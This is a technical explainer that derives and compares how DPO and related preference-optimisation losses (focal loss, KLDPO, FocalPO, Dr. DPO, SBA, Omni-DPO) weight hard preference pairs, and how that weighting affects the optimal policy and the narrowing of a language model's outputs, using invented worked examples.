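# How weighting hard preference pairs can narrow a language model's outputs

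## Preference pairs, hard pairs and sharpening

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with the choice made by a person or another model. Many loss functions put more of the training signal on pairs that the model still gets wrong. One suspected side effect is a narrower range of outputs.

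### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to train on preferences, takes two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model that scores responses, then tune the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss can replace both steps. Most of the losses relevant here derive from this method, known as DPO.

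The derivation is short. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. It also borrows the older objective: maximise reward, minus β times the divergence from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The policy (the model in training) that maximises this objective has a closed form. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model,

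π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( reward(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. But if one solves the equation for the reward, Z appears only as a constant that both responses to a prompt share, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves a quantity anyone can compute from the two models, the margin:

m = β × [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ]

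The preference probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and the DPO loss on the pair is −log p.

In an invented example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a natural-log probability of −40 and the rejected one −30. Partway through training, the policy gives them −38 and −33. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so m = 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, p is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. DPO's gradient on the pair scales with 1 − p, here 0.38, so pairs with a lower p get more weight.

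In this example, p = 0.62 is the implied probability that the chosen response is the better of the two. The probability that the policy will write that response is e^(−38), which is practically zero. The margin m compares the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities since training began. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so every pair starts with m = 0, p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

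β sets the exchange rate between log-probability and margin. At β = 0.01, a common setting, the same pair would have a margin of 0.05 and a p of 0.51. A smaller β therefore lets the policy travel much further from the reference model before the loss on a pair levels off. The sign of the margin does not depend on β at all.

### Several meanings of "hard"

For a loss like DPO, a hard pair is most naturally one with a negative margin, meaning that the policy has moved in favour of the rejected response relative to the reference model. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. It multiplies the DPO loss by a power of p, which shrinks these pairs' share of the loss, and compares this with multiplying by a power of 1 − p, which enlarges it.

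Other researchers call a pair hard when its two responses are close in quality, as judged by whoever labelled the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap by subtracting the rejected response's rating from the chosen response's. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs rated by language models, roughly half the pairs have a gap below 1.0, and the paper's cut-off of 0.5 marks 7,387 pairs as difficult. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also sorts pairs by score gap, into easy (3 or more), medium (2) and hard (1). *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), which studies image generators, uses the gap between reward-model scores and drops the closest pairs as ambiguous. None of these labels changes as the model learns. They also don't measure how difficult the prompt is. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum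 Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats prompt complexity as a separate axis, since one response to a difficult question can still be clearly better than the other.

A pair can also be hard because the model learns it late. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its margin stays above 0.4. Tracking this for every pair takes a lot of computation, so they use validation loss as a proxy. They train on half the data, compute the DPO loss on the other half, and average over three runs. Across four models, the two measures correlate at 0.92 to 0.93. Late-learned pairs don't seem to be just labelling mistakes, because performance still dropped when the researchers flipped the labels on the hardest 40%, though they ran this test on only one model and one small dataset.

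Validation loss is −log p, so a pair's validation loss is above 0.69 exactly when its margin is negative. This margin is computed under a different model from the one in training. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by the signed margin under a model that has already been through preference training, and count those with the lowest margins as the most difficult. For any one model, sorting by lowest margin gives the same order as sorting by highest loss. Yet Qi and colleagues keep roughly the hardest tenth of the data, while Gao and colleagues discard the hardest half of UltraFeedback, and both report gains. Their margins come from different models, so they may not be classing the same pairs as difficult.

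Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call a pair misranked when the policy gives the rejected response a higher raw likelihood than the chosen one, regardless of the reference model. The pair worked through above is misranked, with log-probabilities of −38 for the chosen response and −33 for the rejected one, even though its margin is positive. The reference model favoured the rejected response by 10 nats, so at β = 0.1 the margin must exceed 1.0, where the loss is 0.31, before the policy favours the chosen response.

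Such flips were rare when Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially misranked had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss, although the training loss had fallen steadily. Response length distorts this measure, because longer responses have lower probabilities and people tend to prefer longer responses. Four publicly available preference-tuned models ranked only 40 to 42% of pairs correctly by raw likelihood, and 53 to 54% by length-normalised likelihood.

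The result on flips shows that DPO rarely corrected the raw likelihood order. Liu and colleagues confuse this order with the implicit reward's ranking when they motivate their method, citing the result as evidence that DPO fails to correct pairs the implicit reward ranks wrongly before training. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, so before training every margin is zero and it does not favor either response in a pair.

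The table compares the worked pair (A) with a second invented pair (B). The validation losses are also invented, because real ones would come from another model.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, log-probability, reference → policy | −40 → −38 | −20 → −26 |
| Rejected response, log-probability, reference → policy | −30 → −33 | −50 → −44 |
| Margin at β = 0.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Preference probability | 0.62 | 0.23 |
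| Ratings, chosen and rejected | 8.0 and 7.5 | 9 and 4 |
| Validation loss | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Negative margin? | no | yes |
| Small rating gap? | yes | no |
| High validation loss? | yes | no |
| Rejected response more likely? | yes | no |

Pair B is the only pair that is hard by margin, and it looks easy by every other measure. DPO still gives it about twice the weight of pair A (0.77 against 0.38), because DPO's weight on a pair depends only on the margin. When discussing how a loss divides its gradient among pairs, it is therefore best to use "hard pair" only for a pair with a negative margin and to spell out the other senses.

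### Sharpening

Sharpening is one way a model's outputs can narrow. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes it as the concentration of probability on outputs that were already plausible under the model. The cleanest version is the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses α to control the degree of sharpening.

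Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. At α = 2, these become about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. The order is unchanged, but the ratio of the highest probability to the second highest grows from 2.4 to about 5.8. The entropy (the average negative log-probability) falls from 1.03 to 0.55 nats. As α grows without limit, the probability of the most likely response approaches 1.

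Lower entropy alone does not establish sharpening. If training changed the same four probabilities to 0.01, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.83, the entropy would again be 0.55, but most of the probability would be on what used to be the least likely response. Establishing sharpening also requires checking that probability moved toward responses that were already likely under the starting model.

Sharpening whole responses also differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. For example, a model might begin with word A with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or with word B with probability 0.4, followed by the only possible ending. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities token by token raises A's probability to 0.69. Doing the same over complete responses lowers it to 0.18, because each of the ten responses starting with A has a probability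 of only 0.06, while the single response starting with B has a probability of 0.4.

Sharpening can help or hurt, depending on which responses are already likely. Xiao and colleagues prove that, on tasks with right and wrong answers, a small increase in α raises the chance of a correct response exactly when correct responses have a higher average log-likelihood than incorrect ones under the current distribution. In the example above, sharpening helps if the 0.60 response is correct, but if the 0.25 response is correct, its chance drops to 0.14.

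The claim examined here is that the more gradient a loss gives to hard pairs, the more it sharpens the model's output distribution. The supposed mechanism is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves most of that probability to the response that is already most likely.

### Measures of diversity and quality

Predictive entropy is the most direct measure. It is the entropy from the four-response example, estimated by sampling responses from a real model. Researchers calculate it differently (some average per token), so values from different papers are hard to compare. It also doesn't account for meaning, so ten paraphrases of one answer count as ten outcomes.

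Two other metrics require less computation but measure only wording. Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in each sampled response overlap with those in the others, so a higher value means less diversity. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in the text by the total number of n-word sequences. Neither detects when two differently worded solutions use the same idea. Distinct-n also drops as responses get longer, because common words recur.

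These measures can give conflicting results. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports all of them for a 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model. One DPO variant, which replaces the usual divergence from the reference model with a chi-squared one, had clearly lower entropy than plain DPO (2.37 against 2.80) and lower distinct-1 (0.279 against 0.336), both signs of less diverse output. But its self-BLEU was also lower (0.134 against 0.145), so by that measure alone it would seem more diverse.

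For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It captures a kind of diversity that matters in practice. Suppose the four-response distribution applies to two problems, and the correct answer is the 0.60 response on one and the 0.10 response on the other. Sharpening at α = 2 raises average pass@1 from 0.35 to 0.43 but cuts average pass@16 from 0.91 to 0.66. However, pass@k ignores variety among correct answers, and at large k it can reward lucky guesses.

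Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model, prefers the model's response to a rival's. It measures quality but hardly measures diversity. Each prompt gets only one response, so a model's win rate doesn't fall if it would give the same answer every time it saw that prompt. Judges can also favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, reports a length-controlled win rate beside the raw one.

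Qi and colleagues use another entropy, that of the preference probability, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), as a sign of how uncertain a model is about a pair. It has little to do with the range of outputs because it compares only two fixed responses. Every pair starts training at the maximum, 0.69 nats, whether the reference model spreads its probability over thousands of responses or puts nearly all of it on one. In pair A it has fallen to 0.66, while the two responses together hold less than one part in 10^14 of the policy's probability. Changing the probabilities of those two responses alone could not visibly change the entropy of the outputs, so any narrowing has to come from the same update's effect on all the other responses.

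## How different losses divide the gradient among pairs

For most of the losses in this section, the gradient a pair contributes during training is the product of two factors. The first is how fast the loss falls as the pair's margin, m, rises, and the second is how the margin responds to a change in the model's parameters. The second factor is the same for every loss built on DPO's margin, so for the same model and pair, the gradients of two such losses differ only in the first factor, which is a single number. Plotting that number against m gives the weight curve, w(m).

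### The DPO weight

The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). The derivative of −log p is therefore −(1/p) × p(1 − p), which is −(1 − p), and the weight is its size:

w(m) = 1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^m)

DPO's full gradient on one pair is

−β × (1 − p) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, pushing the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight is close to 1 when the model ranks a pair badly wrong and close to 0 when the margin is large and positive. It is 0.88 at m = −2 and 0.12 at m = 2, a ratio of 7.4, or e². For any positive m, a pair with margin −m gets e^m times the weight of a pair with margin m.

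The falling weight also restrains training. If every pair had a weight of 1, the loss would be −m, which has no minimum, and training would keep lowering the rejected response's probability however low it already was. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate. DPO itself therefore puts some emphasis on hard pairs, and the other losses increase or decrease it.

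A loss whose weights depend only on the margin m gives every pair the same weight, w(0), at the first step, because every margin is still zero. Choosing a different loss of this kind changes the size of that step but not the relative weights of the pairs.

The pairs' weights diverge as their margins spread out, and β controls how quickly that happens. A pair reaches m = 2 after its chosen response has gained 20 nats relative to its rejected one at β = 0.1, or 200 nats at β = 0.01. At the lower setting, a pair at m = −0.05 gets only 5% more weight under DPO than pair A from the previous section.

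### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection in computer vision, where easy examples can dominate training. It multiplies the usual loss by a power of 1 − p:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Both parts of this product change with the margin, so the product rule gives two terms:

w(m) = (1 − p)^γ × [ (1 − p) − γ p log p ]

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for DPO in *Omni-DPO*. The first term is DPO's weight multiplied by the focal factor. The second term is also positive, because log p is negative. It arises because a higher p lowers the focal factor as well as −log p.

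At γ = 1, the weight at m = −2 is 36 times the weight at m = 2, and at γ = 2 it is 221 times. These figures assume that the gradient passes through the focal factor. Treating the factor as a constant during the gradient step changes the weight to (1 − p)^(γ+1) and the ratios to 55 and 403. Two implementations with the same γ can therefore differ noticeably in how strongly they favor hard pairs.

Most of the contrast between hard and easy pairs comes from lowering the weight of the easy ones. Going from DPO to focal loss at γ = 2 raises the weight at m = −2 only from 0.88 to 1.08, while the weight at m = 2 drops from 0.12 to 0.005. A pair that the model ranks very wrongly has hardly more influence than one it ranks moderately wrongly. At γ = 1, the weight is 1.01 at m = −6 and 1.00 at m = −2.

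### KLDPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar emphasis for a different reason. They want a model that still performs well when its users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the dataset. Their method, KLDPO, minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the dataset within a set Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original.

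The worst reweighting has a known form: each pair's share is proportional to e^(loss/τ), where the temperature τ controls the intensity. Since the loss is −log p, this exponential equals p^(−1/τ). Multiplying by DPO's own weight gives, before normalisation,

w(m) = p^(−1/τ) × (1 − p)

The formula treats the shares as constants during the gradient step, which is the correct way to differentiate a worst-case loss. At τ = 1 it simplifies to e^(−m), so the weights at m = −2 and m = 2 are 7.39 and 0.14, a ratio of 55. For any τ, the ratio of the weight at −m to the weight at m is e^(m(1 + 1/τ)).

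A focal factor held constant would give the same ratio with γ = 1/τ, but the focal weight levels off for very hard pairs, while KLDPO's keeps growing exponentially. At τ = 1, a pair at m = −6 gets 55 times the weight of a pair at m = −2. If the first pair's preference label is reversed, that pair can dominate the batch's gradient.

Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1 on their benchmark models. At τ = 0.1, the ratio between m = −2 and m = 2 is about 3.6 billion. At τ = 0.005, margins of only ±0.02 produce a ratio above 50. KLDPO can therefore concentrate the gradient on a few pairs very early in training, when DPO and focal loss still weight all pairs nearly equally.

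### FocalPO

Liu and colleagues set out to do the reverse of focal loss. They first flipped the sign of the exponent, which gives a factor of (1 − p)^(−γ). This grows without limit as p approaches 1, and they often saw gradients turn into invalid numbers. They replaced it with p^γ, which they present as an approximation:

loss = −p^γ × log p

w(m) = p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ log p)

Replacing the original factor with p^γ changes the weights as well as numerical stability. With the original factor, the weight of a very hard pair still approaches 1, as in DPO, and the factor mainly raises the weights of easy pairs. With p^γ, the weight of a very hard pair falls towards zero. This matches the stated aim better, but the two weight curves are similar only where the margin is not strongly negative.

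At γ = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues use in all their main experiments, the weights differ only slightly from DPO's. They are 0.71 at m = −2 and 0.12 at m = 2, a ratio of 6.0, compared with 7.4 for DPO. Hard pairs still get much more weight than easy ones, but a little less than they would under DPO.

For γ = 0.05, setting the derivative to zero puts the curve's peak at a margin of about m = −2.2. The weight there is 0.71, compared with 0.47 at m = 0. The model gives such a pair a preference probability of only 0.10, so the pairs with the most weight are ones it ranks clearly wrongly. Liu and colleagues describe the curve as bell-shaped, with its peak at margins close to zero, but γ would have to be about 0.42 for the peak to be at zero.

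A larger γ creates a different problem, because the factor 1 + γ log p becomes negative once p falls below e^(−1/γ). For any pair below that threshold, the update reverses direction, lowering the chosen response's probability and raising the rejected one's. At γ = 1, the threshold is 0.37, or a margin of about −0.54. The loss is then −p log p, which approaches zero as p approaches either 0 or 1, so the model can reduce it by becoming confidently wrong. At γ = 0.05, the threshold is about two in a billion, a margin near −20, and the reversal should rarely matter.

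An appendix by Liu and colleagues contains a hint of this. They prove that the FocalPO loss is at most γ times the entropy of the preference probability plus 1 − γ times the DPO loss. As γ approaches 1, the DPO term disappears from the bound, leaving only the entropy, which is as low for a confidently wrong ranking as for a confidently right one.

The small γ also makes their comparison between emphasising hard pairs and emphasising easy ones uneven. They used focal loss at γ = 1 to emphasise hard pairs and FocalPO at γ = 0.05 to emphasise easy ones. The ratio at ±2 is about five times DPO's for focal loss and about four-fifths of DPO's for FocalPO, so focal loss departs from DPO much more than FocalPO does.

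### Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO also rests on a set of reweightings near the original data, but it picks the most favourable one instead of the worst. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, restate its loss, which, with t for its temperature, is

loss = −t × log( average of p^(1/t) )

Differentiating this gives each pair, before normalisation, the weight

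w(m) = p^(1/t) × (1 − p)

Dr. DPO differs from KLDPO only in the sign of the exponent. KLDPO gives high-loss pairs more weight because they may represent users whom the dataset underrepresents, while Dr. DPO gives them less because they may be labelling errors.

The weight peaks at m = −log t. At t = 1, it is p(1 − p), which is symmetric around m = 0 and largest there, and pairs at m = −2 and m = 2 both get 0.10. Below t = 1, easy pairs get more weight than hard pairs equally far from zero. As t becomes very large, the loss approaches DPO.

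FocalPO is nearly a special case of Dr. DPO when γ is small. In that case, 1 + γ log p is close to p^γ, so the FocalPO weight is close to p^(2γ) × (1 − p). FocalPO at γ = 0.05 therefore has almost the same curve as Dr. DPO at t = 10, apart from normalisation. The Dr. DPO curve peaks at −2.3 and has a ratio of 6.0.

Wang and colleagues apply this tilt to a model that trains on its own answers. They sample many answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. If the vote is close, the label is less reliable, so they tilt more strongly towards pairs the policy already ranks correctly. They also normalise within each prompt, so the tilt moves weight only between that prompt's pairs. Standard Dr. DPO normalises over all pairs, so a prompt whose pairs all have low p can lose weight to other prompts.

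In this setup, the reference model at each adaptation step is the policy from the previous step, so all margins return to zero when a new step begins. If each adaptation step contained only one gradient update, the tilt would have no effect at any temperature.

### A fixed margin

SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model, asks the chosen response to win by a fixed target amount. Applied to DPO's margin, a target δ gives

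loss = −log σ(m − δ)

w(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(m − δ))

where σ is the logistic function. This is DPO's curve shifted to the right by δ. Liu and colleagues argue that the margin term reduces the high weight DPO puts on wrongly ranked pairs. In relative terms that is true. At δ = 1 the ratio between m = −2 and m = 2 drops from 7.4 to 3.5. But no pair loses weight in absolute terms. The weight at m = −2 rises from 0.88 to 0.95, where it has little room left to grow, and the weight at m = 2 more than doubles, from 0.12 to 0.27.

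ODPO, another variant that Liu and colleagues discuss, uses labelled rewards to set a separate target for each pair. The weight it gives a pair therefore depends on the labels as well as the margin.

SimPO replaces DPO's margin with the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by β. No reference model cancels the starting values, so pairs get different weights from the first step. A pair gets extra weight if its chosen response is initially less likely per token than its rejected one.

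### The SBA loss

Kim and colleagues' Bregman preference optimization fits the model's implied odds that the rejected response is better, R = e^(−m), to the odds in the data. Any strictly convex function h defines a measure of the mismatch, and one choice of h gives DPO. Kim and colleagues propose another, the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has a parameter λ.

They report each loss's gradient as a multiplier on the gradient of R, and that multiplier is easy to misread as the weight on a pair. For DPO it is 1/(1 + R), which is largest for pairs the model already ranks correctly. R changes by −R for each unit of margin, so one has to multiply by R to get w(m). For DPO this gives R/(1 + R), which is 1 − p again. For SBA it gives

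w(m) = ( e^(−(λ+1)m) + e^(λm) ) / 4

The 4 is a scaling constant that makes the weight at m = 0 equal to DPO's 0.5.

Replacing m with −m multiplies this expression by e^m, whatever the value of λ. The weight at m = −2 is therefore 7.4 times the weight at m = 2, as in DPO. The same holds for every loss in the Bregman family, because for a general h the weight is R² h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R, and swapping R for 1/R divides it by R. All these losses have the same ideal solution as DPO because they share this ratio.

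The curves still look very different. At λ = −0.5, which Kim and colleagues describe as close to DPO, the weight is e^(−m/2)/2. It falls steadily as the margin rises, but it has no upper limit for hard pairs. At λ = 1, the weight is 13.7 at m = −2, 0.5 at m = 0 and 1.85 at m = 2. It is lowest at m = 0.23 and rises on both sides.

Kim and colleagues present a higher λ as a way to emphasise pairs on which the model is confident. Under the formula, it also raises the weight of pairs that the model confidently ranks wrongly, and by more. When λ is positive, the weight of correctly ranked pairs grows with their margins, so the weighting no longer slows the growth of those margins. This fits the paper's finding that a larger λ spread the reward margins more widely.

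### The weights side by side

The table gives the weights at three margins. The last column shows the hard pair's share of the total weight in a batch with one pair at each margin. The weights for KLDPO and Dr. DPO are shown before normalisation, which doesn't change the last two columns.

| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | Ratio, m = −2 to m = 2 | Hard pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 59% |
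| Focal, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.028 | 36 | 69% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.0049 | 221 | 78% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 55 | 87% |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 6.0 | 55% |
| FocalPO, γ = 1 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | negative | reversed |
| Dr. DPO, t = 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 23% |
| DPO with fixed margin, δ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 49% |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 7.4 | 67% |
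| SBA, λ = 1 | 13.68 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 7.4 | 85% |

Comparisons down a single column can mislead, because a higher learning rate can make up for a lower weight curve. How each row divides its weight matters more, but the ratio is an incomplete measure of emphasis on hard pairs. Focal loss at γ = 2 has four times KLDPO's ratio, yet it gives the hard pair a smaller share, because its high ratio comes mostly from giving the easy pair very little weight, and the pair at zero keeps a substantial amount. SBA at λ = 1 has the same ratio as DPO but gives the hard pair 85% of the total. An experiment comparing the two therefore varies the shape of the curve while keeping the ratio fixed.

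The shares also depend on the mix of pairs. Suppose that, late in training, a batch has nine pairs at m = 2 and one at m = −2. The hard pair gets 45% of the weight under DPO, 40% under FocalPO at γ = 0.05 and 10% under Dr. DPO at t = 1. Under focal loss it gets 80% at γ = 1 and 96% at γ = 2. So a focal factor can make the model learn almost entirely from the few pairs it still ranks wrongly, including any that are mislabeled.

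### Omni-DPO's performance factor

DPO's loss has no extra multiplier, but its gradient still weights pairs unequally, as the DPO weight shows. Peng and colleagues start from the complaint that DPO treats all pairs equally, which is true only of the loss. They first add the plain focal factor and find that it makes training unstable, judging by the size of the gradients.

The focal factor stays high until the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses exceeds the reference model's gap. If the reference model already strongly favours the chosen response, the policy has to favour it even more strongly before the factor falls. Peng and colleagues argue that this pushes the policy to overfit pairs it already handles well.

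Their replacement, the performance factor, drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens:

u = β × [ log π(chosen) / length(chosen) − log π(rejected) / length(rejected) ] − threshold

factor = ( 1 − σ(u) )^γ

The threshold is the same for all pairs. Training became more stable with this version. The version changes both the length normalisation and the reference term, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

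The new factor also changes which pairs count as difficult. Suppose that all four responses in pairs A and B from the previous section are 20 tokens long, the threshold is zero, γ is 1 and the β in this factor is 2. The plain focal factor is 0.38 for pair A and 0.77 for pair B, while the performance factor is 0.62 for A and 0.14 for B. The order reverses because the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response in pair A and to the chosen response in pair B. Omni-DPO puts more weight on pairs whose chosen response is not yet sufficiently more likely per token than the rejected one, and these pairs may not be hard in the sense of having a negative margin.

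No single curve w(m) can describe the result, because the loss still contains −log p with DPO's ordinary margin. If the gradient passes through the factor, one pair's contribution, leaving aside the quality weight, is

−( 1 − σ(u) )^γ × [ (1 − p) ∇m − γ σ(u) log p ∇u ]

The first term moves DPO's margin and the second moves the per-token gap. The two terms push in different directions when the responses differ in length. As with SimPO, the weights are already unequal at the first step, because u varies from pair to pair even though every m is zero.

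Omni-DPO also multiplies each pair's loss by a quality weight, the logistic function of a constant times the difference between the two responses' ratings. When the chosen response has the higher rating, this weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can at most halve a pair's influence relative to another's, though Peng and colleagues say that it filters out ambiguous pairs. A last term raises the likelihood of highly rated chosen responses that have become less likely than under the reference model. It acts only on the chosen response, so it doesn't push the rejected response down any further.

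## How the weighting changes the policy that minimises the loss

A weight curve also affects where training would settle if it ran to completion. The effect appears when annotators disagree. Suppose a fraction q of them prefer response 1 to response 2, and the remaining 1 − q prefer response 2. The dataset then contains the same two responses in both orders. If the margin is m in the majority's order, it is −m in the minority's, so the average loss is

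q × L(m) + (1 − q) × L(−m)

A small increase in m lowers the first term at the rate q × w(m) and raises the second at the rate (1 − q) × w(−m). At the minimum the two rates are equal:

w(−m) / w(m) = q / (1 − q)

The left side is the ratio computed at m = 2 in the previous section. It determines how far the policy moves for a given level of agreement.

### Which losses keep DPO's optimum

For DPO the ratio is e^m, so the best margin is log( q / (1 − q) ), which makes the preference probability p exactly q. Another loss has the same optimum for every q only if its ratio is also e^m at every margin. This condition is sufficient if the weights are also positive, because as p increases, the average loss then falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards.

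A loss is strictly proper if only the true probability minimises its expected value. *DPO Unchained* (2025) notes that DPO's log loss has this property, and that every proper loss corresponds to a Bregman divergence. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues prove that, given enough model capacity, all their Bregman losses, including SBA, lead to the same policy as DPO. That policy multiplies the reference model's odds of response 1 against response 2 by ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β).

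The optimal margin is smaller than DPO's if the ratio grows faster than e^m, and larger if it grows more slowly. For KLDPO the ratio is e^(m(1 + 1/τ)), so the optimal margin is DPO's divided by 1 + 1/τ. For Dr. DPO the ratio is e^(m(1 − 1/t)), so the optimal margin is DPO's divided by 1 − 1/t, provided t is above 1. Both methods divide each pair's weight by a normalising constant, which cancels from the ratio because it is the same for every pair in the dataset. The cancellation is only approximate when an implementation computes the constant separately for each batch.

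The table gives the optimum when three quarters of annotators agree (q = 0.75). The last column is e^(m/β), the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of response 1 against response 2.

| Loss | Optimal margin | Preference probability | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, and SBA at any λ | 1.10 | 0.75 | 59,000 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 490 |
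| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 61 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 240 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 210,000 |
| Dr. DPO, t = 10 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 200,000 |
| Dr. DPO, t = 1 | none | approaches 1 | unlimited |
| DPO with fixed margin, δ = 1 | 1.78 | 0.86 | 55 million |

The margins are smaller because every minority label becomes a hard pair once the policy favours the majority's response. At DPO's optimum, three majority labels with a weight of 0.25 each balance one minority label with a weight of 0.75. At the same margin, focal loss with γ = 1 gives each majority label a weight of 0.12 and the minority label 0.82. The minority label's weight is then more than twice the majority labels' total, so the margin shrinks until the two sides balance.

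This suits KLDPO's aim of protecting underrepresented users. Under Dr. DPO at t = 1, the ratio is 1 at every margin, so the minority labels never offset the majority labels and the margin grows without limit. This is a reasonable outcome if the minority labels are mistakes, as Dr. DPO assumes, but if they reflect a real difference in taste, the policy fails to reflect the preferences of a quarter of the annotators.

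FocalPO's optimum of 0.77 is only a local minimum. FocalPO's loss on the minority label, −(1 − p)^γ × log(1 − p), rises at first as p grows but falls back towards zero as p approaches 1. The average loss therefore also approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity, well below its value of about 0.53 at p = 0.77. But at γ = 0.05, the average loss rises from p = 0.77 until the margin is near 20, which at β = 0.01 means a relative change of 2,000 nats. Training that starts from a margin of zero is very unlikely to get past that point.

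### Smaller margins and sharpening

When labels are noisy and there is enough data, extra weight on hard pairs leaves the policy closer to the reference model, which is the opposite of what the sharpening claim predicts.

The four-response distribution from the first section shows the effect on entropy. The reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.03 nats. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the most likely response to each of the others, and annotators are evenly split between any two of the other responses. With β = 1, chosen for readability, DPO's optimum raises the top response's probability to 0.82 and lowers the entropy to 0.64 nats. Focal loss at γ = 1 raises that probability only to 0.74, with an entropy of 0.82 nats.

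If annotators prefer the least likely response instead, the extra weight on hard pairs leaves the outputs less diverse than DPO would. DPO's optimum raises that response's probability from 0.05 to 0.14 and the entropy to 1.16, while focal loss raises the probability only to 0.09 and the entropy to 1.10. A smaller margin means a smaller change, which results in less sharpening only when the preferences favour responses that were already likely.

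KLDPO's smaller change is exactly what DPO would produce with a larger β. At τ = 0.1, its optimum is the same as DPO's with β multiplied by 11. Focal loss has nearly the same effect. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) shows that focal loss for two classes is a proper loss applied after a fixed transformation that makes the model's prediction more confident. The model can therefore minimise the loss with a raw prediction that is less confident than the true probability. In the paper's example, if 80 of 100 identical cases are positive, the model's best prediction at γ = 2 is about 0.62.

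They also prove that, for any prediction, this transformation multiplies the margin by a factor between γ + 1 − log(γ + 1)/2 and γ + 1, and they fit this factor numerically as 0.95γ + 0.85. Dividing DPO's optimal margin by the fitted factor gives 0.61 for γ = 1 and 0.40 for γ = 2, both within about 0.01 of the table. The fitted factor is 1.8 for γ = 1, so at its optimum, focal loss with γ = 1 acts much like DPO with β raised by 80%.

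### Focal loss as an entropy regulariser

Research on image and text classifiers reached a related conclusion several years earlier. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, were looking for a way to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident. They proved that, for γ of at least 1 and up to a constant,

focal loss ≥ KL divergence from the labels − γ × entropy of the prediction

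A low focal loss requires a prediction that fits the labels but has high entropy. In numerical solutions of the two-class case, the optimal probability always moved towards 0.5.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved the two-class result the same year. For any positive γ, the prediction that minimises focal loss is less confident than the true probability, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The order of the classes doesn't change, so a policy that minimises focal loss still favours the response the majority prefers. With more than two classes, the minimiser can also be overconfident, but a preference pair has only two outcomes.

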